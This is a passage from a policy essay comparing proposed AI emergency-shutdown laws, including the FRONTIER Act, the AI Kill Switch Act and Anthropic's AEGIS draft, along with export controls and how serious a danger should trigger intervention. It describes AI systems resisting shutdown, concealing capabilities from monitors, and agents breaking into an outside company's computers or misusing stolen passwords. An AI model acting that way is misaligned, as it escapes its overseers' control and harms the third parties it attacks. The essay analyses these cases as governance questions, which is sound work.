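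These time limits apply to the order, not to the developer's repairs. American banking law sets a deadline by which the regulator must close a bank that hasn't recovered, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the restriction expires unless the government justifies it again. A developer with a fault it can't find could therefore return to the market because an overworked department missed a deadline. But a government acting only out of dislike for a developer would have to invent new reasons every three months and defend them in court.

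The developer can challenge a final order in the federal court in Washington, which may overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order normally stays in force during the case, so the developer has to comply while challenging it, as with a Superfund order.

Lori Trahan, one of the two lead sponsors, published a summary of a revised version of the bill on 19 November. The July bill would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas such as incident reporting and outside audits. The revision would let states keep stricter laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, so the July version remains the best guide to the emergency procedure.

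### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) relies on events rather than predictions. It would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, could order a company to do so after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

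- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

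The company gets no chance to fix the problem before the department issues an order. The bill's 30-day cure period covers only trivial or technical breaches of the law. The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the department doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting it.

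It is doubtful whether the Hugging Face breach would have counted. All four kinds of incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and this one began inside a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises this problem and also notes that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. OpenAI had not released its prototype, so the prototype presumably had no customers and earned no revenue.

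The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that agents that have broken into another company's computers have left that environment. It could also argue that the agents were pursuing an unintended goal, because OpenAI had asked for exploitation but not for an attack on a real company. The second model in the attack might also have met the commercial conditions if OpenAI was already selling it. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, and OpenAI could point out that the evaluation was still running. The department would probably have had an arguable case, which is a weak basis for an emergency order.

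Developers deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown so that they can correct the behaviour before anyone relies on the model. They might test less if every such result could lead to a government order, which is a good reason to exclude tests. But that reason applies only to what happens inside the test environment. The bill could keep the exclusion for those results and drop it as soon as an agent reached an outsider's system, much as the Commission official proposed for Europe.

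| | EU AI Act, articles 92–93 | FRONTIER Act, July text | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A breach of duties or a serious systemic risk | An imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident that has already happened |
| Chance to fix first | A right to respond unless urgent; optional dialogue | Yes, unless urgency rules it out | No |
| Who decides | European Commission | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
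| How long | No fixed limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | No fixed limit |
| Must or may | May | May | May |

The Marlow example shows how much the choice of trigger matters. When Marlow's agent first uses a stolen password in March, it is acting in a high-stakes setting in a way that neither Marlow nor the hospital intended. That might well be a loss-of-control scenario under the Kill Switch Act, and the government could issue an order before Marlow had tried any fix. But the same agent might never qualify under the FRONTIER Act. Its failure costs the public $100 million in the earlier game, a tenth of the bill's threshold for property damage, so it would qualify only if the Secretary foresaw more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from one incident.

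But the Kill Switch Act might not cover Marlow. With 400 customers, Marlow would have to earn an average of $1.25 million from each to reach the Act's $500 million revenue minimum. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has no revenue minimum and depends on how much computing power was used to train the model. A smaller company whose agent manages hospital supplies could therefore fall outside both bills, although its failure might hurt more people than a problem in a popular chatbot.

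### Other proposals and where they stand

On 16 October, *Politico* published a leaked draft of the AEGIS Act, which Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. The bill would let the government act against a model only if it had a court order and there was an imminent risk of catastrophe. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) gives cyberattacks and biological weapons as examples of such risks.

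Two proposals from late 2026 go much further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) find in *The strongest AI bills yet* that both, like the revised FRONTIER Act, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Its sponsors describe "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

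A licensing system such as the MONITOR Act's differs from a last-resort promise because the government examines the model before anything has failed. The developer has to convince the regulator that the model is safe, and loses money while it waits for approval. In an emergency procedure, the government usually has to find the danger itself, and delay harms the public. Licensing is better suited to dangers that testers can find before release. Licensing would have done little about Marlow's agent if the misuse of passwords appeared only after months of work in real hospitals.

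A bill's default outcome when officials do nothing can matter as much as the formal powers it gives them. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes another bill, the American AI Security Act, which would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a new model, with the option of 30 more. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Under the Kill Switch Act, a shutdown order stays in force if officials do nothing, while under the FRONTIER Act a provisional order lapses. Understaffing at the responsible agency would therefore benefit the developer under the American AI Security Act and the FRONTIER Act.

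| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee; revised summary published |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| AEGIS Act | A draft by Anthropic |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican |
| MONITOR Act | A bill by Senator Schiff |
| American AI Security Act | In the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees |

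None of these is law. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to start again in the next one. Representative Ted Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, wants to pass the Kill Switch Act before then. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's other lead sponsor, thought in September that a combined AI package could get a vote in December. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Senate was also negotiating a separate draft in September, which would let the government block unsafe models but override state laws.

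California may act sooner. Its governor's proposals include emergency shutdown orders and a requirement that companies build off switches their own AI can't compromise. Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that these are only recommendations to a legislature that returns on 7 December, but that the incoming governor has promised to follow through. The state's attorney general is already suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attacks.

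### Three weeks without Anthropic's newest models

The American government has already made one large intervention without any of these bills. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest models. The controls took the models offline for just under three weeks. Lau and colleagues describe the episode as a standoff that affected AI politics in Washington and around the world.

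Export controls regulate who may receive a technology. The government can impose them without finding that the developer has failed to fix anything, or giving it time to try. The main American export-control law, passed in 2018, also exempts most such decisions from the usual rules on administrative procedure and judicial review. Anthropic therefore had much weaker protection than it would have under the FRONTIER Act, which provides for written findings, a hearing and expiry dates.

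The episode shows that a government can stop a frontier model quickly without an exhaustion condition. It also weakens the fear that a restriction without a time limit will necessarily become permanent, since this one ended sooner than a 45-day provisional order might have. However, the government had no statutory test for when the models were safe enough to return, so other developers can't learn from their return what they would have to fix in a similar case. It is also hard to say whether the restriction prevented any harm, because no one can observe what would have happened without it.

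Officially, the administration prefers a voluntary approach. Its executive order of 2 June invited developers to give the government early access to some models for up to 30 days, and explicitly ruled out using that framework to require licences. But Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise what the administration already does. A company that knows the government can take its models offline may not feel free to decline a voluntary review.

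The FRONTIER Act would partly close this route. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could go to court to block any other order based on that risk. But the government could still restrict a model for a different reason, such as keeping it from a foreign rival. A president who found the new procedure too slow would have an incentive to give that reason instead, and a court would have to decide whether it was genuine.

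### How serious the danger should be

Tech Times UK reports that critics called Anthropic's draft bill autocratic and said it would let technology companies decide how many deaths were acceptable. Hashim (2026) complains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill would arguably make it legally harder than it is today to prevent the release of a dangerous model. The government didn't need a judge's permission to impose the June restriction, which suggests why.

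The main argument against high thresholds is the expected loss from waiting. Suppose that stopping a model for 45 days would cost its developer and customers $500 million, and that the model might cause a disaster costing $50 billion. If an order to stop the model would reliably prevent the disaster, it is worth issuing when the chance of disaster during those 45 days is above 1 percent. An official who had to show that disaster was more likely than not could not issue the order at a chance of 10 percent, and would have to accept an expected loss of $5 billion to avoid a cost of $500 million.

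A threshold based on harm that has already occurred can be met even later. If an attack as short as the one on Hugging Face shut down a hospital network, an authority that had to wait for a tenth death would be unable to step in during the days the attack lasted.

Defenders of high thresholds worry first about mistakes. Public bodies have few people who understand frontier models, and officials under pressure may confuse an embarrassing fault with a dangerous one. An order to stop a model also does harm if hospitals depend on it. In the example, stopping a model with no replacement would cost $5 billion and would be justified only if the chance of disaster was above 10 percent. The right threshold therefore depends partly on how well customers have prepared to manage without the model.

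They also worry about political abuse. A government that can switch off a company's main product can punish the company for supporting the opposition or refusing a contract. The American government restricted Anthropic's models about four months after the company refused its request for unfettered military access. The timing doesn't prove that the refusal caused the restriction, but it gives other developers a reason to consider that possibility before refusing a similar request.

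The same numbers can be used to estimate roughly how much abuse would outweigh the benefits. If the average justified order removes a 2 percent chance of the $50 billion disaster, it saves an expected $1 billion and costs $500 million, for a net gain of $500 million. A groundless order wastes $500 million. The power then does more good than harm as long as justified orders outnumber groundless ones. This estimate leaves out the harm done by threats, because a count of orders doesn't include cases where a developer gives in to an improper demand to avoid one.

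Requiring a judge's approval is a reasonable protection against abuse, and it need not take long. American federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side. The more serious weakness of Anthropic's draft is that it combines a court order with a demanding test of imminence. A judge could instead approve a short, narrow order on much weaker evidence and require stronger evidence before extending it.

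The FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach, since a provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. But the Secretary must believe there is an imminent catastrophic risk even to restrict one use of a model. Cutting off an agent's access to payments for ten days would require the same kind of danger as shutting down the whole model. Banking law seems a better guide because it provides milder steps for earlier signs of trouble.

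The bill's threshold may also be lower than it sounds. The potential harm must be large, but the bill is vague about how likely it must be, because any "foreseeable and material" risk of that much harm can count. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this means the risk has to exist now, but the disaster doesn't have to be close. A model with a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster next year might qualify. Courts could well read the phrase more narrowly, and a Secretary who expected that would hesitate to act.

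Anthropic had reasons both to fear political abuse and to protect its business, so its draft doesn't show which concern mattered more. Six weeks after the leak, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation. It included independent tests, government authority to block models that failed them, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that some safety experts still thought this too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders propose to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, which would leave officials no threshold to judge.

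### A duty to decide

The FRONTIER Act never requires the Secretary to impose an order, though the Secretary must lift one once the danger has passed. The Kill Switch Act and the European law also let officials decide whether to intervene. If hospitals complained about Marlow in March and the responsible minister did nothing until September, none of these provisions would oblige the minister to act.

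Some discretion is unavoidable, because nobody has found a measure for AI that works even as well as capital does for banks. A rule that automatically shut down any model after two unauthorised actions would halt hospital deliveries over trivial errors. But a law can require officials to decide without dictating what they decide. The FRONTIER Act contains half of such a rule. The largest developers would have to hire independent verifiers, who must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The bill's emergency section sets no deadline for the Secretary's answer. If the Secretary had to issue an order or give Congress written reasons for refusing within, say, five days, they would at least have to justify not acting.

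Giving several agencies similar powers could make the problem worse, as in the volunteer's dilemma. If Congress passed both bills, Homeland Security might wait for Commerce to act on a risk, and Commerce might wait for Homeland Security to confirm an incident. Making the FRONTIER Act the exclusive route, as the bill proposes, would reduce this confusion, but then nobody else could act on a catastrophic risk if the Secretary of Commerce refused.

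### Stopping a model is not a rescue

All these powers are restrictive. The European Commission can request that a developer reduce a risk, and the Secretary of Commerce would have to describe any repair that would make a model safe enough to return. In both cases the developer still has to do the work. The provisions don't supply government engineers or fund a replacement for customers who lose their service. If Marlow received an order in June, its agent would stop misusing passwords, but several hundred hospitals and freight firms would lose their deliveries the same day.

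The Kill Switch Act comes closest to dealing with this. When Homeland Security writes its rules, it would have to consider requiring companies to prepare a range of responses, including moving an operation to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. It would also have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. These provisions resemble the fallback models that the LessWrong post proposed. However, the department would not have to adopt the measures it considers, and the developer would have to supply any backup. An earlier version of Marlow's model might have the same fault, and a bankrupt Marlow could not run either version.

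Officials can reduce the damage an order causes by limiting what it covers and how quickly it takes effect. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary restrict particular uses, customers or means of access, and would require each order to include a timeline for compliance. The Secretary could immediately stop Marlow's agent from making payments, ban new customers, and give hospitals two weeks to move their medicine orders. The two weeks would help only if the hospitals had another way to place those orders.

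A government order could serve as the trigger for the Standby Office's promise. The government would then decide whether Marlow had failed, and the conditions for lifting the order would define what the thirty engineers' repair had to achieve. But the office could then help only once the government's threshold for an order was met. If that required the Secretary of Commerce to find a risk of more than 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, Marlow's customers could lose hundreds of millions of dollars before anyone owed them a replacement. The office would need a lower threshold for sending help than the government needs for ordering a stop, because needlessly sending two engineers to read logs in March would do far less harm than needlessly ordering a stop.
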